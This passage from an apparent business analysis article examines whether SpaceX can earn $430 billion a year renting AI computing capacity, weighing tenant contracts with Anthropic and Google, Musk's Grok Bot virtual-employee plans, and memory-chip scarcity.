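Prior also quoted Dauvin Peterson, an analyst at 22V Research, who came away from the call expecting demand to stay strong at least through 2027. That forecast reflects what SpaceX told investors, not independent evidence about customers.

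To earn $430 billion a year from computing, SpaceX would need the equivalent of almost twelve customers each paying what Anthropic will pay from December.

AI developers can rent computing with investors' money for a while, but eventually the money has to come from people and businesses that use AI. If employers paid $200 a month for each worker who used AI, and every dollar reached SpaceX, it would take about 180 million workers to produce $430 billion a year. That is more than the number of people with jobs in the United States, and other companies that sell computing would need customers too.

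Optimists argue that companies will pay much more for AI that does a whole job. If a virtual employee were worth $50,000 a year, fewer than 9 million would produce the same revenue. Musk said in August that he wasn't sure there would be any digital task AI couldn't do by the end of 2027. SpaceX is preparing to sell businesses Grok Bot, which he says can work in a team as a virtual employee. He expects Grok Bot may eventually use most of the company's computing capacity.

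If Musk is right about Grok Bot, SpaceX's business will change, because SpaceX will have to find the product's users itself. A tenant like Anthropic pays for the machines it rents whether or not its own products sell, at least until it can leave. Musk said Grok Bot was growing faster than any product he had ever seen and that people used it more over time, but he gave no figures for users or sales.

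SpaceX may also struggle to meet its capacity target while keeping its prices high. Musk argues that scarce memory chips will keep rents high. If chips stay scarce, SpaceX can grow more than sevenfold only by taking a much larger share of the available hardware. If memory makers expand faster than he expects, SpaceX and its rivals will all find hardware more easily, and rents should fall.

Better AI models could raise or lower demand for chips. Musk pointed out that small models are improving so fast that even an old H100 might one day do the work of a human engineer. That would make each chip more valuable, but it would also let a customer do the same work with fewer chips. SpaceX needs demand for AI work to grow faster than the models' efficiency.

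SpaceX's growth plans will get an early test in the spring of 2027, when Anthropic and Google can first leave. If they did, SpaceX could still delay some of its later sites, because its buildings take four or five months to construct. It would be harder to back out of chip orders it had already placed.
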